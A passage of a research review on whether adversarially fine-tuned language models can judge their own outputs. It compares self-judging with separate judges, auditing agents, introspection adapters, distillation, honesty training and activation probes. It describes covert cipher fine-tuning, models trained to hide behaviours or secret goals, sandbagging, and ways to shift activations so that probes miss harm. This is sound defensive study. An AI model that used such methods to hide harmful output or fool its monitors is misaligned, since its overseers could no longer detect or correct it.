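Another experiment suggests that training data can change a model's self-reports without much change in its behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on bad medical, sports or financial advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but gave about the same share of harmful answers. An adversary would want a model to rate itself as less misaligned, which may be harder to achieve. When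 the consciousness examples came after the bad advice, the models did rate themselves as less misaligned, but they also became less harmful.

An adversary with write access doesn't have to rely on such side effects and can train the model specifically to describe itself as safe. Even an adversary who can only supply training data may not need a special method if the harmful file passes inspection, since bad legal or security advice alone was enough to produce an inverted model.

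## How do self-judging and separate judging compare on the same altered models?

Two experiments have compared an altered model's verdicts on its own conversations with those of a separate judge whose weights the adversary never touched. In both, a data-only adversary had trained the model to handle harmful requests in a code. This favoured self-classification, because the altered model could read the code and the separate judge had never learned it. The advantage of self-classification ranged from very large to none, depending largely on how the separate judge treated text it couldn't read.

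### GPT-4 as a judge of its own coded answers

Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, altered GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI had given them early access to so they could look for weaknesses. The altered model refused all 520 harmful requests in a standard test when they were written in plain English, but complied with 99.4% of them when they were written in a secret code, and answered in the same code.

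The researchers then asked the altered model whether its coded answers were harmful. It flagged 99.2%, or about 516 of the 520, while unaltered GPT-4 flagged 4.2%, or 22. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded answers as the correct labels.

Since nearly all the answers were harmful, a model that flagged everything would have done just as well. As a check, the altered model also judged a second, less harmful model that used the same code but complied with only about 26% of the requests. The altered model's verdicts agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded text 95% of the time, while a judge that flagged everything would have agreed only 26% of the time. Even if every disagreement was a false alarm, the altered model would have wrongly flagged only about 7% of the harmless answers.

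This check is weaker than it looks, partly because the harmless answers were almost all refusals, which are easy to tell apart from compliance. Halawi and colleagues also describe the texts in this check as the second model's "harmful generations". They probably mean all its answers to harmful requests, but if they mean only the harmful answers, the 95% doesn't measure false alarms.

### What the unaltered judge did with text it couldn't read

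The unaltered GPT-4 did not pass nearly everything as harmless, even though the 4.2% figure suggests that it did. It was told to choose from three labels, and the full results show how it used them.

| GPT-4's label | Coded answers | Same answers, decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.2% | 99.4% |
| Refusal | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Unclear | 91.1% | 0.0% |

The judge labelled nine in ten answers "unclear", meaning that they neither refused nor contained recognisable harm, so an operator could see that it hadn't understood them. Blocking every answer labelled "unclear" or "harmful" would have stopped 496 of the 520, or 95.4%, without relying on the altered model. This rule also blocks harmless text that the judge can't understand, but that may matter little for a customer-service chatbot, since few customers use secret codes.

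The rule fails if the judge doesn't detect the code. Halawi and colleagues altered GPT-4 a second time with a code that reads as ordinary English. Once decoded, 95.1% of the answers were harmful, but the unaltered GPT-4 flagged only 9% of them in coded form and otherwise treated the text as innocent writing. The researchers think that single words, such as the name of a drug, caused some of the flags. The altered model's score of 99.2% is for the first code, on which a cautious separate judge could have done nearly as well.

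### Does a judge need the same knowledge as the model it judges?

Halawi and colleagues proposed self-classification because fine-tuning had given the altered model an ability the base model lacked. They cite Wei and colleagues' principle of "safety-capability parity", which holds that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Even an honest judge can't tell whether an output is harmful if it can't understand that output.

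Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They rewrote the decoded harmful answers in two widely known codes that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. The unaltered GPT-4 flagged 99.2% of the answers in one code and 99.4% in the other. The judge and the answers were the same as before, so the judge's failure on the private code came from not knowing that code.

In diagnosis theory, a tester's coverage is the share of faults it detects. The altered GPT-4 has high coverage and the unaltered GPT-4 has very low coverage, but only the unaltered model is sure to report its findings honestly.

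In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measure such a difference in knowledge by giving a text to the model that wrote it and to an outside model, then recording how much it improves each one's accuracy on some task. The gap is 1 − I₂/I₁, where I₁ is the writer's improvement and I₂ is the outsider's. It is 0 if both improve equally and 1 if the outsider doesn't improve.

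One experiment trained models to keep track of a series of coin flips in notes that used private codewords. Reading the notes raised the writer's accuracy by 52 percentage points, while an outsider that knew half of the codewords gained 37 points. The gap, meaning the share of the writer's gain that the outsider missed, was therefore 0.29. It was 0.92 for an outsider that knew none of the codewords and close to zero for one with the same training as the writer.

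Their other results suggest that a judge can often do its job with less knowledge than the model it judges. When Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in worked solutions but left the numbers alone, an outsider could still use the text to answer the question, but could no longer tell whether it contained a remark about being tested. A judge therefore needs only the knowledge its verdict depends on, and it can infer some of that itself. In the coin-flip experiment, the gap shrank when the outsider had to reason for longer before answering, and its reasoning more often contained the correct meanings of the codewords.

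But a newer judge isn't always better. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a code and measured how well other models could extract a secret from the text. Judges based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help with decoding, or that the newer models have stricter safeguards against engaging with such text.

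Halawi and colleagues warn that self-classification can give a false sense of security, because it means extracting "trusted useful work from a potentially compromised system", and an adversary could also train the model to refuse any safety evaluation. This is plausible because their own altered model refused harmful requests in English but complied with encoded ones. It had already learned to treat two kinds of prompt differently, and could learn to treat judging prompts differently too. An operator would notice if the model refused to judge, but not if it falsely judged an output harmless.

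### The CIFR benchmark

One model and one code with a self-classification score are a thin basis for comparison. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a larger test called the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark, or CIFR. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary material, such as general conversation and protein science, and on harmful material in seven different codes. They then compared four monitors:

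- **Self-reflection.** The fine-tuned model judged the request and the answer it might give.
- **A frontier model.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which the adversary couldn't alter, judged the request and the answer.
- **A moderation service.** OpenAI's classifier for harmful text screened the material.
- **A probe.** The researchers trained a small classifier on the activations of several fine-tuned copies.

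The table shows a selection of the results, along with averages over all seven codes. The two hardest codes look like ordinary writing.

| Test | Self-reflection | Frontier model | Moderation service | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune: general chat | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary fine-tune: protein science | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| More conspicuous code, new to the probe | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 |
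| First hard code, in the probe's training | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Second hard code, new to the probe | 0.885 | 0.807 | 0.002 | 0.993 |
| Average of all seven codes | 0.964 | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.994 |

On the five easier codes, Claude Sonnet scored a perfect 1.000 and the altered models scored between 0.997 and 0.999. Nobody had taught Claude these codes, yet it did far better than the unaltered GPT-4 had in 2024. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Youstra and colleagues told both language-model judges to look out for encoded messages and gave them examples. They also told Claude to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. Claude could therefore reject a message it couldn't read if it noticed that the message was in code, which is much the same as blocking everything that GPT-4 had labelled "unclear".

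The altered model's knowledge mattered on the two hard codes. Out of every 1,000 harmful requests in the first code, the altered model would miss 126 and Claude would miss 542. In the second, the altered model would miss 115 and Claude 193. But the altered model wrote out an analysis before its verdict, while Claude had to answer with a single word. Anwar and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps an outsider decode a text, so some of the altered model's lead may come from writing out its analysis. Claude and Llama also differ in many other ways. An unaltered Llama 3.1 70B with the same judging prompt would have been a fairer comparison, but CIFR didn't include one.

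### What the CIFR scores leave out

Every coded request in Youstra and colleagues' benchmark was harmful, so the accuracies for the seven codes are only detection rates, and a monitor that rejected all coded text would score 1.000. This makes it hard to say how much of the altered models' success came from understanding the messages, because they knew the codes but also had instructions to reject them.

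The same problem affects the probe. Every coded request in its training was harmful, so it may have learned to recognise coded text in general. Its training also included one of the two hard codes. It scored 0.968 on a conspicuous code that it had not been trained on, lower than both language-model judges. A probe trained only on plain English did poorly on new codes, and adding one family of codes to its training improved it greatly. So the probe also needed some relevant knowledge, which the defender supplied.

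Near-perfect scores can also mean that a test is easy. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that a simple word-count classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98 when the test material resembled its training material. That study used different data, but its result is a reason to give little weight to the difference between 0.96 and 0.99 on a single benchmark.

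No adversary tried to defeat any of the monitors. Youstra and colleagues list the lack of adaptive attacks on the probe as a limitation. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that in other areas of language-model security, defences have often looked robust against a fixed set of attacks and then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

The omission matters more for self-reflection, because the adversary supplies the judge's training data. Youstra and colleagues call this kind of monitoring "untrusted" because an adversary can choose data that undermine the fine-tuned model's ability to judge. But the harmful training sets in CIFR were designed only to make the model answer harmful requests in cipher, so the scores of 0.874 and 0.885 come from tests in which nobody had tried to corrupt the judge.

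### Later experiments

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) rebuilt both 2024 alterations on GPT-4.1. They added six other harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate each model 20 times. Claude had to decide whether the whole model was dangerous, rather than judge a single output. It could read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run programs. With all these tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes at a false-positive rate of 1%.

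At the same false-positive rate, Claude caught 1.4% of the harmful fine-tunes when it could only question the models, and 23.1% when it could only read the training file. With all its tools, it learned both codes from examples in the file, wrote its own harmful requests in them and decoded the answers. GPT-4 had failed to decode either code in 2024, even with 25 examples. The code that reads as ordinary English was still the harder of the two.

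This weakens the case for self-classification. A data-only adversary has to give the company a file that teaches the model the code. A capable separate judge can learn from the same file, so a defender may not need to rely on the altered model to understand the code. An investigation with the file and the two models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. But a detection rate of 56.2% still lets many harmful models through. The method also offers less protection against a write-access adversary, who can hand over the weights and keep the training file.

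Other researchers have rebuilt the coded models to test other detection methods. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) did so with two open models. *Introspection Adapters* used nine coded models, and its method identified their hidden behaviour in 57.8% of runs. Neither these studies nor Egler and colleagues repeated the comparison between self-classification and a separate judge.

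Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested whether models keep their judgement after other kinds of alteration, but did not use a separate judge. They altered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways, each of which made the models comply with nearly every harmful request. They then asked the models whether such requests broke safety policies and whether a safe assistant should refuse them.

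| Type of alteration | Judgement of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers | Close to the base model in both |
| Direct editing of the weights | Partly degraded in Qwen, close to the base model in Llama |
| Fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers | Collapsed in both |

The altered GPT-4 of 2024 also learned from examples of harmful answers, but its judgement stayed intact. So neither a model's harmfulness nor the general type of training is enough to predict whether it can still judge. The collapse in Llama's judgement may partly reflect broader damage, since its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 77% to 2% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. An operator would probably notice that drop. Kabir and Tiganj also caution that they didn't fully match the training settings across methods or repeat the training runs. Even so, their results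 are a good reason not to expect 99.2% from altered models in general.

### When is the altered model the better judge?

Which judge catches more harmful outputs depends on how well each one detects harm and how often the adversary corrupts the altered model's judgement. Suppose the altered model catches a share k of harmful outputs if its judgement is intact and none if it is corrupt, while a separate judge catches a share s. If c is again the share of harmful fine-tunes that corrupt the judge, self-classification catches a share k(1 − c) on average, so it beats the separate judge only if c is below 1 − s/k.

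| Test | Altered model, if intact (k) | Separate judge (s) | Altered model is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, blocking only "harmful" | 99.2% | 4.2% | 96% |
| GPT-4, separate judge also blocking "unclear" | 99.2% | 95.4% | 4% |
| CIFR, first hard code | 87.4% | 45.8% | 48% |
| CIFR, second hard code | 88.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| CIFR, average of the other five codes | 99.8% | 100% | Never better |

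The first two rows describe the same judges and the same 520 answers. Blocking unclear text lowers the threshold from 96% to 4%, so the advantage of self-classification in the 2024 experiment depended heavily on how the operator handled text the separate judge couldn't read.

The experiments measured k and s, which depend on a judge's knowledge, but not c, which depends on what the adversary wants. No training set in either experiment targeted the judge, so adding more codes or larger models of the same kind would improve the estimates of k and s but still wouldn't measure c. If an adversary corrupts the judge every time, self-classification catches nothing, so even a separate judge that catches 4.2% is better.

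Researchers could test this case directly by training models to judge their own harmful outputs as safe, although a failed attempt would rule out only the methods they tried.

An operator can still benefit from the altered model's knowledge by blocking an output if either judge flags it. On the first hard code in CIFR, this rule would catch at least 87.4% of harmful requests if the altered model's judgement is intact, and 45.8% if it is corrupt. The operator has to accept both judges' false alarms, but a corrupt verdict of "harmless" can't let through anything the separate judge flags.

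## Can a defender get trustworthy judgements out of an altered model?

An altered model may understand outputs that no other model can read, as GPT-4 did with its coded answers. A defender would therefore like to use its knowledge without trusting its verdicts. Computer scientists found a way to do this for some ordinary programs in the 1980s. Their method doesn't work for judgements of harm, but researchers have had some success getting altered models to describe what is wrong with them.

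### Checking a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum proposed the idea of a program checker, which Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed. A checker is a separate piece of code that decides whether a suspect program has answered a particular question correctly, and it may put further questions to the program along the way. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reprint Blum's definition. If P(I) is the program's answer to question I, then for any whole number k that the user chooses:

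- if the program answers every question correctly, the checker reports "correct" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ;
- if P(I) is wrong, the checker reports "buggy" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

Both conditions must hold for every program that always produces an answer, including one that an adversary wrote. Checking should also take less time than solving the problem from scratch. Otherwise, running a correct program and comparing the answers would count as checking, and anyone who could do that would not need the suspect program.

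Matrix multiplication is a simple example. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, A and B. Faster methods are complicated and easy to get wrong. To check a program's answer, S, the checker picks a random list of n numbers, r, and compares Sr with A(Br), as UC Davis' *Lecture 10* explains. This takes only 3n² multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a version in 1977 in which each number in r is 0 or 1.

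Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50.

| Random list r | Br | A(Br) | Sr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
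| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |

The check finds this error half the time, and it finds any wrong answer at least half the time. If S is wrong, then S − AB contains a nonzero number d, say in column j. The matching row of (S − AB)r equals d times the jth number in r, plus terms that don't depend on that number. At most one of the two possible values for that number, 0 or 1, can therefore make the total zero. Twenty independent rounds miss a wrong answer at most one time in a million. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, those rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

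An adversary who wrote the program and knows exactly how the check works can't do any better, because the program has to commit to S before the checker picks r.

This checker never runs the program on a second input. Kompella and Adleman built one that does. It checks a calculation used in encryption, the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, using the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. For example, the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 7 is 5, but suppose the program returns 4. The checker picks a random f, such as 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷. If the program correctly returns 2 and 3, the checker multiplies 4 by 2 and gets 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. This should match the remainder for 3⁷, which is 3, so the program has a bug.

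A program could still pass this test by being consistently wrong. If it always used 2 in place of 3, for example, its answers would obey the rule. The checker therefore works out a few easy cases itself, such as 3¹. It then tests the rule on random exponents, from small to large, so that each stage relies on answers it has already tested. The checker uses the suspect program for most of the arithmetic but makes the decision with its own code.

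### Why harm is different

In terms of diagnosis theory, a checker is a second unit that the adversary cannot alter. It can be much simpler than the program it tests because mathematical rules connect the answers to different questions, and these rules hold no matter who wrote the program.

Judgements of harm have only loose rules of this kind. A harmful text usually remains harmful in translation, so a defender could ask an altered model about both versions and compare its answers. But a model that calls everything harmless would pass every comparison, just as the program that used 2 in place of 3 would satisfy the rule for exponents.

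Kompella and Adleman's checker catches that program by working out an easy case. A defender can similarly test a model on texts that people have already labelled, which would expose a model that calls everything harmless. But no rule extends the result from those texts to a new one. Breaking a long text into short, easy pieces doesn't solve this, because each step in a set of instructions may be harmless even when the whole is harmful.

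A checker, as defined, also requires every question to have a correct answer, but people disagree about borderline cases of harm. None of this rules out a checker for harm. But a short piece of code that could recognise a wrong verdict on any text would have to encode a great deal about harm, and the defender could then use that code as the judge.

The methods researchers have tried on language models are weaker. They rely on altered models' reports about themselves and try to make those reports more honest.

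### An adapter that makes a model describe itself

Models sometimes describe themselves accurately after harmful fine-tuning, but not reliably. Shenoy and colleagues, in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a low-rank adapter that makes such descriptions more common. They did this in five steps:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a clean model, Llama 3.3 70B, to give each one a known behaviour. One copy played down fire risks, for example, and another added mistakes when a user asked it to correct spelling.
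2. They wrote questions for each copy, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and paired them with an accurate description of its behaviour in the first person.
3. They trained a single extra adapter on all the copies. At each step they attached it to several copies and adjusted only the adapter's numbers, to make the accurate descriptions more likely.
4. They had the adapter produce descriptions of copies they had held back, and trained it further to favour the accurate descriptions over the false ones.
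5. They attached the finished adapter to models that other researchers' methods had altered, and asked similar questions.

M stands for the clean weights, Δᵢ for the change to copy i, and R for the new adapter. Training looks for a single R that makes M + Δᵢ + R describe behaviour i for every i. Since R is the same for every copy but the correct descriptions differ, R has to make the model's answer depend on Δᵢ and can't simply store the answers. The defender hopes that R will also work for a new Δ they know nothing about.

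The main test used *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that was trained to play a fictitious AI system with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, and then trained not to confess. The training used four combinations of methods. An AI investigator questions each model with the help of one tool and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

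With the introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The six-point lead is modest, and allowing ten guesses is generous. On its own, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models that answer harmful requests in code, as the altered GPT-4 did. They ran the test five times on each model, and each time another model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The adapter's answers showed that the models complied with harmful requests, but none of the answers mentioned the codes. The adapter had not been trained on anything like these codes, so this is a sign that the method can work on unfamiliar alterations. But it missed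 two of the nine models in all five runs, and a defender with only one run would have missed others.

The method works better with larger models. Shenoy and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on behaviours similar to those in the adapter's training. The share of correct descriptions the models gave of their own behaviour rose from 37.7% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 77.3% for the largest, with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Even a very small adapter, attached to a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance on the largest model. This suggests that the altered model already holds most of the information and that the adapter mainly helps the model report it.

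The adapter also raises many false alarms. It often describes a behaviour from its training when the model has none of them, especially when attached to the clean model. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. Its answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time for these models, and 15.8% of the time for comparable models without that behaviour. Such an answer is therefore only about twice as likely for a model that deliberately underperforms as for one that doesn't. If 1% of a company's models did so, one such answer would raise the probability that a given model deliberately underperforms from 1% to about 2%.

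The defender also needs to start from a clean model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two of the *AuditBench* behaviours. The adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after it was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the starting model. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers usually has a clean starting point, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not.

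### Questioning a student of the altered model

An introspection adapter leaves the altered weights in place, so the adversary's changes still affect every answer. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried training a clean model (the student) on the outputs of the altered model (the teacher) and questioning the student instead.

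They had the teachers, which were *AuditBench* models, respond to ordinary chat requests, and trained students to match the teachers' probabilities for each next word. They then asked teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants. The table shows how often each model revealed the hidden behaviour under the most direct instructions. A different training method had taught the "harder to question" teachers not to confess.

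| Teacher | Student | Teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% |
| Main set | Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 18% |
| Harder to question | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 7% |

In the main set, the students seem to have learned the hidden behaviours faster than they learned to conceal them. For some behaviours, the rate at which students admitted to them rose early in training and later fell. The figures for students are the highest rates at any point in training, which is appropriate for a defender who can question a student at every stage and investigate the most revealing answers.

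The training data didn't have to show the behaviour. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on, but its student was trained only on single replies, which can't show this change. The student still described the behaviour in more than 80% of its answers, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from unrelated text written by another model, particularly if both started from the same base model. This may explain why the smaller Llama, which has a different base, revealed so little.

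There were few false alarms. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on the outputs of a teacher with no hidden behaviour, then checked the student's answers for all 14 behaviours. Twelve appeared in at most 1.5% of the answers, and the other two each appeared in 16.5%.

The failure with the harder teachers has two possible explanations. The students may have picked up the teachers' concealment more quickly, or the teachers may have lost the information about the behaviour, leaving little for the students to learn. Prasanna and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words named the behaviour in 5 to 6% of cases for these teachers, against 32 to 41% for the main set.

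With this method, even an adversary with write access to the teacher can influence the student only through the teacher's outputs, much like a data-only adversary. Prasanna and colleagues warn that a teacher able to control the hidden content of its outputs could still withhold the evidence.

### Training for honesty in advance

Before giving anyone else access to a model, a developer can also train it to report its own misconduct. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after each main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the team rewarded honesty in the confession separately from task performance, and the models rarely failed to report misconduct.

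Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a much simpler exercise in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, which gave 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these conversations, including the wrong answers, so that it learned to make mistakes and then admit them.

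They tested it on longer tasks in which hidden instructions gave the model a secret goal, such as booking only one airline's flights regardless of price, and told it not to reveal the goal. When asked, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained version almost always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which is high only if a model admits most real goals and rarely invents one, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. In a longer interrogation, the trained version revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

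The model apparently had to learn to admit its own errors. When Li and colleagues trained it on the admissions but not on the wrong answers, most of the benefit disappeared. The full training also reduced how often the model followed the operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61%. This may have made it slightly more likely to reveal its goal despite being instructed to keep it secret.

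Other researchers have trained AI agents to call a reporting tool whenever they take a harmful action. Across 15 test environments, GPT-4.1 completed a hidden harmful task unnoticed in 56% of attempts without this training and 6% with it. The agents reported their actions less often when the researchers tuned the instructions to defeat the training, for example by describing the harmful task as routine work.

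In most of these tests, the hidden goal came from the prompt, and the model still had the weights from the researchers' honesty training. An adversary who fine-tunes the model changes those weights. Li and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to goals a model acquired in training, and a model might also be unable to describe such a goal.

### Does the honesty survive later training?

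Nobody seems to have tested whether confession training survives an adversary's fine-tuning. The *AuditBench* models give some reason to doubt that it would. According to Prasanna and colleagues, the models in the main set readily described their hidden behaviours before their creators trained them not to confess. Afterwards, they described them in only 22% of answers, even under direct questioning, and the models trained with the other method almost never did. These results show that later training can suppress a self-report, though honesty training beforehand, which these models did not have, might have made them more resistant.

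Honesty can also change when nobody is trying to suppress it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They began with a small Qwen2.5 model that admitted failure in 67.7% of its failed attempts. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not admissions of failure, and repeated the process 20 times.

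The 20 resulting models had similar success rates on the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but their rates of admitting failure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. Ten were above the starting rate and ten below it, so the training had an unpredictable effect on honesty rather than consistently reducing it. Feng and colleagues also restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices made after it. The final rates of admitting failure ranged from 11% to 88%.

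Smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi models showed no such spread, so not every model has this problem. Clear rules also last better. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to open with a polite phrase after one marker in the prompt and not after another, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Training a model to confess in response to one fixed question may therefore help, although an adversary would then know which response to train away.

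Feng and colleagues also made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour during failed attempts. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate across the 20 runs from 0.189 to 0.089, but made the model somewhat worse at solving puzzles. A company that sells fine-tuning could add a similar penalty to its customers' training runs, but an adversary with write access to the weights would leave it out.

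### Who changes the weights last?

Confession training happens before the adversary alters the model, so the adversary has a chance to undo it, whereas an introspection adapter is added afterwards. *Split Personality Training* describes another way to intervene late, by storing the honest behaviour in an adapter that stays off while the model does its normal work. A developer could keep this adapter private and attach it only to question the model.

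Against a data-only adversary, the defender has the advantage of acting last. The company has the clean weights M and runs the training, so it can use the same procedure to make hundreds of practice models and train an adapter R on them before the adversary uploads anything. The adversary never sees R and can't adjust the finished weights in response to it. The adversary can still upload examples that teach the model to deny its behaviour, as *AuditBench* did, and R will miss some of the resulting models. But the company can improve R at any time and retest old models with the new version.

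A defender may gain nothing by making the last change to a model if the adversary can write to its weights. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) showed that such an adversary can make introspection adapters largely fail without noticeably changing what the model does. An adapter is only a set of changes to other weights, so its effect depends on those weights. Because the adversary has chosen them, the defender can't be sure what the adapter will do.

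The matrix checker doesn't have this weakness, because its own code compares Sr with A(Br) and the proof covers every possible S, even if an adversary wrote the whole suspect program. With an introspection adapter, the altered weights help produce the verdict. Combining those weights with R doesn't create a second unit in the sense of diagnosis theory, because the adversary still controls part of the combination.

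A defender could remove that influence by replacing all the altered weights, but this would also discard the knowledge that made the altered model worth consulting. Training a student model is a compromise, because the student learns some of that knowledge from the altered model's outputs alone.

An adversary could also change the weights again after a successful audit, in which case the audit would no longer describe the model in use. A company that relies on an introspection adapter therefore has to lock the weights once it has questioned the model. Merrill and Medley point out that many proposals for auditing models don't specify when the auditor controls the model and when the adversary does.

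## Is a monitor that reads the altered model's internals a separate monitor?

A monitor that reads the altered model's internals is only partly separate from that model. Unlike introspection adapters, it reaches its verdicts with weights that the defender controls, but it still reads activations that the altered model computed. Such monitors are popular because they need little compute and can pick up information that never appears in the model's text. They are only as trustworthy as the activations they read, and the adversary may be able to change those activations without changing what the model writes.

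### How a probe works

As a model processes a word, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe turns one such list, h, into an estimated probability that the text is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b)

w is a list of fixed numbers as long as h, w · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Software flags the text if p reaches a threshold.

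Suppose h has only three entries. If w = (1.5, 0.5, −1), b = −1 and h = (2, −1, 0.5), the total is 1 and p is 0.73, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text. If fine-tuning lowers the first activation from 2 to 1, the total falls to −0.5 and p to 0.38, and the same probe no longer flags the text.

The defender fits a probe by running the model on labelled examples, recording the activations and finding the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. They then set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts.

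The defender controls the probe's weights w, its bias b and the threshold, but the adversary influences the activations h, because the altered weights compute them. If an alteration shifts the activations by δ, the probe's score, w · h + b, changes by w · δ. The score stays the same if the shift is at right angles to w, but a fairly small shift along w can keep the probe from triggering.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and later used them as monitors. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate judge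 would take about 8 billion.

One system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe to read every conversation and pass about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. But they could only write prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the system would work against an adversary who changes the weights.

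### Sharing all but the last layer

A monitor can also reuse most of the main model. Suppose a model has 40 layers. The first 39, called the shared backbone, run once. Their activations go both to the original layer 40, which continues the model's normal work, and to a copy of layer 40 retrained to detect harm.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared such monitors with separate classifiers of several sizes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained all of them on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The table shows the computation each one uses as a share of the main model's. The figures for monitors that read the main model's internals are illustrative, because the model's true architecture is confidential.

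| Monitor | Extra computation | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Below the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe, with a running average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to one costing 25% |

The averaged probe did badly because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the score of a short dangerous passage. Using the peak of a running average of the word-by-word scores largely avoids this. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

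These monitors read the user's prompt but not the model's answer. The human-written attacks in the test came from people who were attacking other models and didn't know about these monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore call for tests with attackers who target the monitors directly.

*HyperSafe* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that fine-tuning has made less safe. It attaches a small side network that reads the main model's activations at several layers and adds 3 to 4% to the parameter count. If the network scores a prompt as harmful, the system refuses it.

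A retrained layer or side network has far more weights than a probe, but it depends on the main model in the same way. The defender trains it on the activations that the shared layers produce during training, and fine-tuning those layers afterwards changes its input.

### What happens when the shared layers change?

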